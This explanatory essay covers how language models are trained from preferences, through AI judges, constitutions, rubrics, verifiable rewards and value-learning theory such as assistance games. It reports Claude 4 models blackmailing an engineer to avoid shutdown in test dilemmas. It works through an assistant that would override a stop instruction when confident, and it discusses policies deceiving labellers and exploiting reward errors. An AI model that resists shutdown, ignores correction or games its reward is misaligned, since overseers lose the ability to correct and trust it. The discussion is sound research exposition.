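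Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better answers, and more comparisons also reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and gave no better quality at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

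Gao and colleagues could not find an equally neat rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, in the form of an upper limit:

quality gain ≤ s√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A small K keeps the policy from making full use of the comparisons, while a K much larger than the other term lets it exploit errors without any prospect of real improvement. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. They have tested how quality grows with M by selecting and reweighting existing answers, but not yet by training a policy or using human labels.

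Developers can also make the reward more conservative. Liu, Shi and Sun describe averaging several reward models, so that the policy gains less reward from errors peculiar to one model, and lowering the scores of answers the reward model is uncertain about. Neither method corrects an error that all the reward models have learned from the same labels.

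## Cheaper substitutes: AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

In 2026, a capable language model can compare two answers for less than a cent, while a person's comparison costs $1 or more. Many developers therefore use models for much of the labelling. They also use rewards that don't need a pair of answers. A model can check one answer against a written list of criteria, and an ordinary program can check a sum or a piece of code.

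### How a model compares two answers

An AI judge is a language model prompted to do a labeller's job. Training on its labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Google did this with the PaLM 2 family of models.

Their prompt opened with instructions. A short version told the model to act as an expert rater and output 1 or 2 for the better summary. A longer one defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as guidelines for human labellers do. Some prompts then gave a worked example. The original text and the two summaries followed, and the prompt ended with "Preferred Summary=" so that the model's next word would be its choice.

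The researchers used the probabilities behind that word instead of the word itself. If the model gave "1" a probability of 0.45 and "2" a probability of 0.30, they rescaled these to 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model then trained on both outcomes, each with its own weight:

loss = −0.6 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.4 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

This loss is smallest when A's score is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than B's. A single human choice would have pushed the gap towards infinity, so the soft label keeps some information about the strength of the preference that the choice would lose.

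AI judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. When shown the same two summaries in reverse order, the largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest did so in 56% of cases, nearly always the second. To cancel this bias, the researchers asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to whichever answer comes first. Answer A gets 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other, which averages to 0.5. The reward model learns nothing from this about which answer is better, but it also doesn't learn a false preference based on order.

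With the short instructions, asking the model to explain its reasoning before choosing raised its agreement with human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%. Worked examples didn't help on that task, and including eight reduced agreement to 69.8%.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues trained one set of policies on human labels and another on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model. The human labels came from OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. People then judged the policies' outputs without knowing which policy had written each one.

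| What people judged | Starting model | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | – | 61% | 61% |
| Replies judged harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. The AI-trained policy was clearly better on harmlessness, but the human labels for that task may have been a fairly weak baseline, since Anthropic's crowd workers had agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

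The study also reports that the judge agreed with human labels on summaries 78% of the time, compared with 73–77% agreement between people on the same dataset. This comparison favours the judge, because the researchers measured the 78% only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted unseen human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness), yet the resulting policies were equally good. Perhaps the human-trained reward models had learned their labellers' habits, which would help to predict the same group's choices without improving the replies.

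The judge was also much larger than the policies, but its labels can't have helped only by passing on a bigger model's abilities. When the researchers used a judge the same size as the policy, people still preferred the new summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

They then dropped the pairs and had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigned to each. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on the same judge's comparisons 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. Human scores had caused OpenAI trouble because labellers became harder to please as the answers improved. An AI judge's standards stay the same unless someone retrains it, which largely removes one of the practical reasons for comparing answers instead of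 scoring them.

Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve summaries. Policies trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for policies trained on human labels alone in the same experiment, a difference that could be due to chance.

### From six cents to less than one

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure assumes OpenAI's September 2023 prices for GPT-4 and two queries per pair, each with 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning. The human figure applies Google Cloud's rate for human labelling, about $0.11 per 50 words, to a post and two summaries totalling 304 words. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers and of setting up the AI judge.

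By that estimate, AI labels were about 11 times cheaper. At the prices Lambert gives for 2026, they are at least 100 times cheaper, and a million would cost less than $10,000. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because people now judge longer and harder material than Reddit summaries.

Speed may matter as much as price. An AI judge can label answers from the current policy as soon as they exist, whereas a vendor delivers human labels in weekly batches that can become outdated as the policy changes. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

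### Putting the principles in writing

A judge told only to pick the better summary has to decide what "better" means. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, gives the judge written principles from a list called the constitution. Lambert describes two stages in the method.

In the first, the model answers a prompt and then criticises its own answer using one principle, such as "Is the answer truthful?" It rewrites the answer and repeats the process with other principles. The developer then trains the model on the final versions. In the deposit case, the truthfulness principle might lead the model to replace answer B's false fourteen-day deadline with a warning that deadlines vary from place to place, but only if the model could tell that the deadline was doubtful.

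The second stage produces comparisons. A judge receives a prompt, two answers and one or more principles, and picks the answer that is better and fits the principles more closely. RLHF then continues as usual with these comparisons in place of human ones.

Human judgement enters mainly when people choose and word the principles. They do this once, instead of judging each of 100,000 pairs, and outsiders can read the result. However, a labeller may dislike an answer for a reason that no principle mentions, and a written list doesn't capture that reaction. Lee and colleagues note that the reward model in the original version learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences.

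The principles have since become longer and more central to training. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, and it treats this document as the final authority on how its model Claude should behave. Claude uses the document to write training data, including conversations, example responses and rankings of responses. The rankings serve the same purpose as human comparisons. OpenAI publishes a document with a similar purpose, the Model Spec, and has described training its models to recall its written safety policies and reason about them before answering.

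*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what such documents can do. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic had taught those models good behaviour mostly with RLHF data from ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools.

The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a Claude 4 model on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted temptation. When an AI judge selected the examples, bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting them by their scores from the preference model used in Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about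 the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these situations. This fits the limits of comparisons, because a reward model trained on pairs of chat replies has little evidence about blackmail. But the experiments didn't include new comparisons of how the model behaves with tools, which might also have helped.

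### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

A developer can also have a model label most pairs and have people check the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose which pairs people should see.

First, a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o labels the better answer in every pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The developer then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the answer labeled better above the other. At the top of the ranking, the gap is large, so the label is probably right. At the bottom, the reward model scores the answer labeled better below the other, even though it trained on that label, which suggests that the label conflicts with the general pattern. The developer reverses the labels at the very bottom without human review and has people check the pairs just above them.

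The next reward model trains on the human-checked pairs, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the more trustworthy AI labels. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset. In total, people label 6% of Anthropic's dialogue pairs and 7% of OpenAI's summary pairs.

Xu and colleagues trained policies with DPO on the results and measured how often an AI judge preferred them to the starting model:

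| Source of the labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels throughout | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The dialogue dataset has about 161,000 pairs. At $1 for a human label and one cent for an AI label, labelling all of it by hand would cost about $161,000, and the mixed method about $11,300.

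The real saving may be smaller, because the researchers collected no new labels for this experiment. When the method called for a human label, they looked it up in the existing dataset. They had already trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that didn't match its predictions, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. This probably made the labels easier for another reward model to predict than fresh labels from people, which would be messier.

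The method can also miss GPT-4o's systematic errors. If GPT-4o consistently prefers answers that confidently state false deadlines, the reward model will learn that preference, and those pairs will rise to the top of the ranking, where the labels seem most reliable. People check a sample from the top before the first round, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. Checking it should reveal a general misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a narrow one.

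### Rewards from a checklist

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. Lambert gives the example of a user who asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its looser principles cover clarity and engaging language. A judge, usually a language model, checks an answer against each item, and the results add up to a reward.

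A rubric for the tenant's question might look like this, if we suppose that answer B contains the same basic advice as answer A:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking for an itemised list with receipts | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions the free dispute service | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests checking the list against the inventory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Is warm and sympathetic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
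| Gives a legal deadline that doesn't apply | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | | 8 | 7 |

Answer A gets 8 of the 14 points, a reward of 0.57, without anyone comparing it with another answer. If the policy later writes an answer like A that also mentions the dispute service, the reward rises to 0.93. Like a demonstration, a rubric can convey something that neither answer mentions.

The rubric also makes explicit some choices that a comparison leaves to the labeller. If warmth were worth 3 points instead of 1, answer B would win by 9 to 8 despite its false deadline. Somebody has to set those numbers, and an error in them affects the scoring of every answer to the prompt. Professionals such as Mercor's contractors write some rubrics. Some developers instead have a model write one for each prompt, sometimes guided by an ideal answer.

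*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that rubrics suit the later stages of training, when the policy is moving towards the highest scores and the reward has to separate very good answers from one another. A rubric should also keep irrelevant features from affecting the score, since an answer earns no points for forty numbered steps unless a criterion requires them. This assumes that the judge applies each criterion strictly. A vague criterion such as "clear and well organised" lets the judge reward an answer for its length or polish.

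### Do rubrics train better policies?

The results so far favour rubrics, but few experiments compare them directly with human preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that policies trained on rubric rewards clearly outperformed those trained on an overall rating from a judge with no rubric. This shows that giving a judge criteria helps, but not whether rubrics are better than human comparisons.

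The closest test is in instruction-following, where *JudgmentBench* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Viswanathan and colleagues that policies trained with rubrics did better than policies trained with preference-based reward models. Instruction-following suits rubrics because an instruction can already be close to a checklist, as in a request for five artefacts from five cultures. There is less evidence from expert fields, which *JudgmentBench* attributes to a lack of data in which the same experts both write rubrics and compare answers on the same tasks.

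The quality of the rubric also matters. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions, using rubrics from two automatic methods and keeping everything else the same. On 500 other questions, the model trained on *Rubricon*'s own rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint than the model trained on the other method's. But the test was also scored with rubrics, which experts had written. If experts tend to leave something out of rubrics, such as whether an anxious patient would understand the answer, neither the training nor the test would show it.

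### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the answers to some questions without a human or AI judge. Suppose a model is asked how much of a $1,200 deposit a landlord owes a tenant who has agreed to deductions of $180 and $95. The correct answer is $925. A program can compare the final figure in the model's answer with 925 and give a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This is called a verifiable reward. For code, the program runs tests instead.

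Typically, the policy answers the same question several times. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Common training methods subtract this average from each reward, so correct attempts get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25, and training makes the correct ones more probable. In a sense this is still a comparison, because the algorithm scores the attempts relative to each other. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from them, much as a labeller's tie adds nothing to a reward model that ignores ties.

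People have to write the questions, solutions and tests for automatic checks, but each check then costs almost nothing to run. These checks are also much harder to game with a warm tone than human or AI judges are, because tone doesn't affect whether a sum is correct. However, they reward correct totals reached through bad reasoning, and code that handles only the tested cases.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training can succeed even when some rewards are wrong. This is encouraging for cheap checks, though random mistakes should do less damage than mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer. The paper points out that even a perfect check doesn't settle what to reward, because a developer may also care about style, consistency or length. No program can check whether the letter to the landlord strikes the right tone, so much of what people ask of an assistant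 still requires some kind of judgement.

### Noisy people and biased models

Lambert's rule of thumb about that judgement is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. Errors from noise point in different directions and tend to cancel out, whereas errors from bias point the same way, so extra labels only reinforce them.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide a bias. Suppose 5% of pairs contain a confident false claim like the one in answer B. A judge picks the right answer in 20% of those pairs and 95% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 91%. Human labellers pick the right answer 70% of the time on every kind of pair. The judge is more accurate overall, but on pairs with false claims its labels favour the wrong answer by 1.39 in log-odds, while the human labels favour the right answer by 0.85.

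Some evidence supports the half of the rule that concerns AI. Lee and colleagues had a judge reason about each pair several times and averaged its verdicts. Going from 4 attempts to 16 changed agreement with human labels by no more than 0.4 points. If the errors had been independent, the extra attempts should have helped more. Lambert also cites findings that models rate their own answers higher than those of other models. This is a particular problem when the judge and policy are closely related, because they may share the same errors, such as the fourteen-day deadline.

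Developers can reduce some biases in AI judges once they know about them. For example, swapping the order of the answers removes much of the bias caused by their position. Biases that nobody has thought to look for are harder to fix.

The rule is too generous to human labels, which contain shared biases as well as noise. Anthropic's workers liked replies with web links that didn't work, and OpenAI's labellers may have rewarded copied sentences because these were easy to verify. Noise is also common. When Xu and colleagues reversed the 25% of dialogue labels that contradicted their reward model, the win rate of a policy trained on all the labels rose from 51.0% to 55.7%, though an AI judge measured the gain.

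The difference between human and AI judges is therefore one of degree, and it depends on how developers collect the labels. Ten experts with time to look things up will probably make more varied mistakes than one model asked ten times, but ten hurried workers who guess what a reviewer wants may not. Lee and colleagues warn against relying on AI labels in medicine, law and employment, where they would treat trained human experts as the gold standard. In any field, developers need labels from another source to find a judge's unknown biases, so careful human comparisons are useful even when a model supplies nearly all the training data.

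### What people still compare

Developers still buy human comparisons. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report released with the model, Anthropic says it uses workers from data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Claude also ranks responses with the help of the constitution, so the company uses both human and AI preferences. Its descriptions of the two don't give amounts or proportions, or explain which kinds of answers people compare and which Claude ranks.

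NVIDIA is more open about how it trains its models. Lambert reports that it trained several recent ones, including Nemotron Nano 3, on a mixture of AI feedback and human preferences collected through Scale AI, and the company has published its HelpSteer comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but reveal little about how they do it.

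Laboratories' secrecy makes it hard to tell whether human comparisons are still worth their price. Academic experiments often find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, yet Lambert reports that leading laboratories consider their human preference data a major competitive advantage. These laboratories may have found that human data gives them finer control over how a product behaves, but no published study has tested this. By contrast, models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

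## Alternatives from value-learning theory

An AI judge or a rubric replaces the human labeller but leaves the rest of the method unchanged. Value-learning researchers study the more general problem of how a machine could infer what a person wants from anything the person does. A tenant who receives answer A might copy half of it into a letter, cross out a sentence, ask about legal fees or close the chat window. Each of these actions is evidence about what the tenant wants. RLHF normally uses none of this evidence and relies on another person's choice between two finished answers.

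### Inferring a goal from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the case in which the observed person always acts optimally. They described all the rewards that fit such behaviour and gave three algorithms for finding one.

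Suppose a woman can reach a shop in two minutes by crossing a lawn or in four by going round it, and she goes round. An observer assumes that she assigns a penalty of c to each minute of walking and w to stepping on the lawn, so the total penalty is 2c + w for crossing and 4c for going round. If she chose the route with the lower penalty, w is at least 2c. On another day, roadworks make the way round nine minutes long, and she crosses the lawn. By the same reasoning, w is at most 7c.

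Any value of w between those limits fits both walks, but different values lead to different predictions about her next choice. Faced with a six-minute detour, she would cross the lawn if w were 3c and go round if it were 6c. Watching more walks would narrow the range but never reveal the unit, because doubling both c and w changes none of her choices. Setting both to zero also fits, since someone with no preferences has no reason to avoid either route. The observer may also have chosen the wrong costs, since she may, for example, have gone round the lawn to pass a friend's house.

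A machine that only copied her could choose which way to walk in places where it had seen her walk. One with a good estimate of c and w could also plan a route for her in a town neither of them had visited.

### A game with a shared goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with a robot that only watches people and adopts their goals. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that infers people's desire for coffee in the morning may want coffee itself instead of bringing it to them. The second is harder to fix, because someone who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching the robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do.

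Their proposal was a two-player game, now usually known as an assistance game:

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal, θ | Yes | No, only how likely each possible goal was at the start |
| Sees | The state of the world and the machine's actions | The state of the world and the person's actions |
| Maximises | Total reward, which depends on θ | The same total reward |

In the main example in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

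If θ is 0.49, staples are very slightly better. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those two items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever its total of 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which holds for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person acting alone would do it only at exactly 0.5.

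The best way to show a machine what you want may differ from the best way to get it yourself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random goals and a program in place of the person. On all three of their measures, the robot estimated the goal better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations.

### When the machine should ask, wait or stop

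In an assistance game, the machine doesn't need a rule telling it to ask questions. Suppose an assistant has drafted a firm letter to a tenant's landlord. Sending it is worth 10 if the tenant wants a firm letter, but −20 if the tenant hopes to rent from the same landlord again. Not sending it is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 for the tenant's time.

Suppose sending a firm letter is worth 10 if the tenant wants it and −20 if not, and asking first subtracts 1. An assistant that is 70% sure the tenant wants the letter can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 from sending it at once. If it asks first, it sends the letter only if the tenant wants it, so it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. Asking stops being worthwhile once the assistant is more than 95% sure. If the tenant is watching and will stop an unwelcome letter, the assistant that is 70% sure can expect 7 from announcing the letter and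 waiting, which is better than asking.

An instruction to stop is then evidence about the goal, and a machine that shares the goal has a reason to obey the instruction. The strength of that reason depends on how reliable the machine thinks the person is. Suppose the tenant stops every bad letter but also mistakenly stops half of the good ones. An assistant that had been 70% sure the letter was good is only 54% sure after being told to stop. Sending the letter would now be worth −3.8 on average, so the assistant complies. An assistant that had been 95% sure is still 90% sure, and by its own calculation it should send the letter anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) warned in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a robot that best served people's preferences would "take control away from an irrational human". Assistance games therefore give a machine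 a reason to accept correction while it is uncertain, but they don't guarantee that it always will.

RLHF usually fits the reward model first and then treats its scores as fixed. During training, the policy gains nothing by finding out what a particular user wants, unless labellers happened to prefer answers that ask. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that rewarding single, highly rated answers discourages clarifying questions and encourages deception, since a policy can earn a high score by fooling the labeller. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's real goal, so a machine gains nothing by tricking the person into approving.

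A theorem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partly supports RLHF. It shows that once a machine can learn nothing more about the goal, the best it can do is maximise the average of the rewards that are still possible. Treating the reward as settled therefore loses nothing if no more evidence is coming and the reward model is a fair estimate of that average. But a conversation brings more evidence at every turn, and reward models have errors that a policy can exploit.

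Christiano and colleagues wrote that their comparison-based method could be seen as an assistance game in which the person may act only by stating preferences. They also kept a little of the machine's uncertainty about the reward. They trained several reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most, although choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks. They then trained the policy to maximise the average of the models' rewards.

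### Comparisons as one kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost anything a person does around a machine as a choice from a set of options:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward implied by the choice)

As in Luce's formula, each option's probability is its share of the total over all the options. When β is 0 the person picks at random, and when it is very high the person always picks the best option. A comparison has two options, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Other kinds of feedback use the same formula with different options:

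| What the person does | Options | Machine behaviour that each option implies |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | The two behaviours shown | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstrates | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The behaviour itself |
| Corrects | Every adjustment the person could have made | The machine's plan, changed to fit the adjustment |
| Switches the machine off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

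Suppose a robot's plan is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3, stopping is worth 0, and β is 1. A person would switch the robot off 95% of the time if the plan were bad and 5% of the time if it were good. After a switch-off, the robot should assign a 95% probability to the plan having been bad and avoid similar plans in future.

Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe to less obvious cases. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. A spotless carpet suggests that people have been walking around it. Praise and punishment tend to depend on what the person expected, so someone who gives a thumbs-down is implicitly comparing the answer with an expected one that nobody has written. This fits OpenAI's experience with scores, which drifted downwards as labellers got used to better texts.

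Because every kind of feedback is evidence about the same reward, a machine can combine them by multiplying their probabilities and can work out which kind to collect next. In simulated tests, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the machine had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning its estimate. OpenAI also used demonstrations before comparisons when it trained InstructGPT.

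The weak point of this approach is that it depends on knowing which options the person had. In a comparison, both are on the screen. For a demonstration, the machine has to assume what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. For example, a labeller who writes advice for the tenant without mentioning the free dispute service may never have heard of it. A machine that assumes the labeller could have written any letter would infer that mentioning the service makes the advice worse. Showing the labeller both options is an advantage of comparisons that the early papers on RLHF did not emphasise.

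### Total reward or distance from the best

When Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare short clips, they assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results,

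regret = V(start) − (reward earned during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from that point.

In one example, a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips both show it starting four steps away. In the first it walks to two steps away, and in the second it walks to six. It loses two points in each, so the total-reward model predicts that people choose between the clips at random. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people choose the first. In a similar example, one car speeds towards a wall it hasn't yet hit, and another scrapes the wall as it escapes a crash. The first car has lost no points so far, but most people would surely prefer the second car's driving.

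Knox and colleagues tested the two models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned the rules of a game in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each square of road cost a dollar or two, but a roadblock raised that cost and a coin lowered it. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

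The average prediction loss, the same measure that developers use to train reward models, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The total-reward model typically gave the participants' actual choices a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model predicted choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. Once there were about 180 preferences, training with either model always produced a nearly perfect driver. With between about 18 and 90 preferences, training with the regret model did so more often. These results all come from one small game whose scoring rules the participants had just learned.

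Knox and colleagues also proved that comparing clips by total reward can leave the goal undetermined. If every step in the robot example earned two more points, each step would gain a point instead of losing one, and the best policy would be to avoid the goal for ever. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices stay the same.

The dispute matters less for a language model that gives one answer and stops. Two complete answers to the same prompt start from the same point and no further reward follows either, so the two models make identical predictions. Their predictions differ in longer conversations. A labeller might prefer "Where do you live?" to answer B because it leads to better advice, although the question doesn't help the tenant yet. A policy that only picks the best next message could use that preference safely. But if the developer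 added up the scores over the whole conversation, the policy might get a higher total by asking question after question. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of confusion.

The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. A labeller who has never heard of the dispute service can't tell how far answer A falls short of the best answer.

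### The same behaviour, opposite goals

Every method so far assumes that people tend to choose what is better for their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the machine also has to learn how people's choices relate to their goals. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They then assume that the machine already has a full description of what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation cannot help.

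Even then, the observed behaviour is consistent with any reward, because for every reward there is some planner that produces it. For example, three different accounts predict every step taken by the woman who walked round the lawn. She may dislike stepping on grass and be good at getting what she wants, she may love stepping on grass and always do the opposite of what she wants, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed set of habits.

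Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, does not single out the right account. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Turning the first account of the woman into the second takes two changes of sign, which add almost nothing to the program's length. The account with no goals is among the simplest possible, because it contains little beyond a description of what she does.

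The true account is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, a true account of a shopper would have to include the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is longer, and their proofs depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. The point about opposite goals is more troubling, and it requires only weak assumptions about the language.

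In the Bradley–Terry model, the parameter β represents how reliably a labeler picks the answer with the higher reward. Reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so labels from someone who always tries to pick the better answer look the same as labels from someone with the opposite tastes who tries to pick the worse one. In Anthropic's harmlessness task, workers did pick the worse reply, and the researchers knew this because they had written the instructions.

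Developers are much more likely to misread some of their labels in this way than all of them. Suppose labellers prefer answer B, with its false deadline, 60% of the time. They might value warmth more than accuracy, or they might value accuracy more but not have checked the deadline. A policy trained on the first explanation will write warm letters with false deadlines.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A machine could start from the same assumptions, which the researchers call normative because they define what counts as a mistake. RLHF already relies on one such assumption, that labellers choose the better answer more often than not.

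Another reply is to learn people's biases along with their goals. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, first assuming that people are nearly rational and then adjusting that assumption to fit their behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that the machine must still assume some limit on the kinds of mistake people can make. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would help a machine account for a hurried labeller missing the false deadline. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a related idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

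A developer can also check for mistakes by changing the conditions under which labellers choose. If labellers switch to answer A once they have time to look up the deadline, their earlier choice was probably a mistake. This check also relies on an assumption, that better-informed choices are closer to what people want, but few would reject it. The theorem applies to demonstrations and corrections too, so it isn't an argument against comparisons in particular. It does imply that collecting more data won't correct labellers' shared mistakes without some assumption about what a mistake is.

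### Why comparisons stayed in use

One practical advantage of comparisons is that they make the formula from Jeon and colleagues easier to compute. Its probabilities require a sum over all the options, and a comparison has only two. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a demonstration of 100 tokens is one of about 10^470 possible texts. Researchers can approximate such sums, but language model developers have mostly avoided the problem by training models to imitate demonstrations without inferring any goal behind them. Demonstrations are also expensive because they have to come from someone who can do the task well.

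Assistance games need far more computation, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner who doesn't know the goal can replace both players, which makes these games much easier to solve than most of their type. But this planner must choose what the person would do under each possible goal. With three possible actions and 20 possible goals, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth and no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. Even so, Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

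In an assistance game, the machine also needs a model of the person. RLHF requires only an assumption about how people choose between two answers, but here the machine has to predict how a person will react to whatever it does, including asking a question or showing a half-finished letter. If these predictions are wrong, the machine will misinterpret real people's reactions.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

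Laidlaw and colleagues took on both problems in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and an assistant helps without seeing the blueprint, which could show any of more than 10^400 possible houses. They earn a point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for every mistake.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped the person. Most of its early guesses about the hidden blueprint were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions improved it a little, but the researchers warn that this could teach an assistant to keep the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's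 next move, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to compare possible plans.

Training required a simulated person. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people and tried several ways of imitating them. Real people finished 80% of a house in ten minutes. A simulation that planned perfectly finished the whole house, and one that only copied the recordings finished 41%. The researchers used a combination of copying and planning, which finished 75%, close to the human result.

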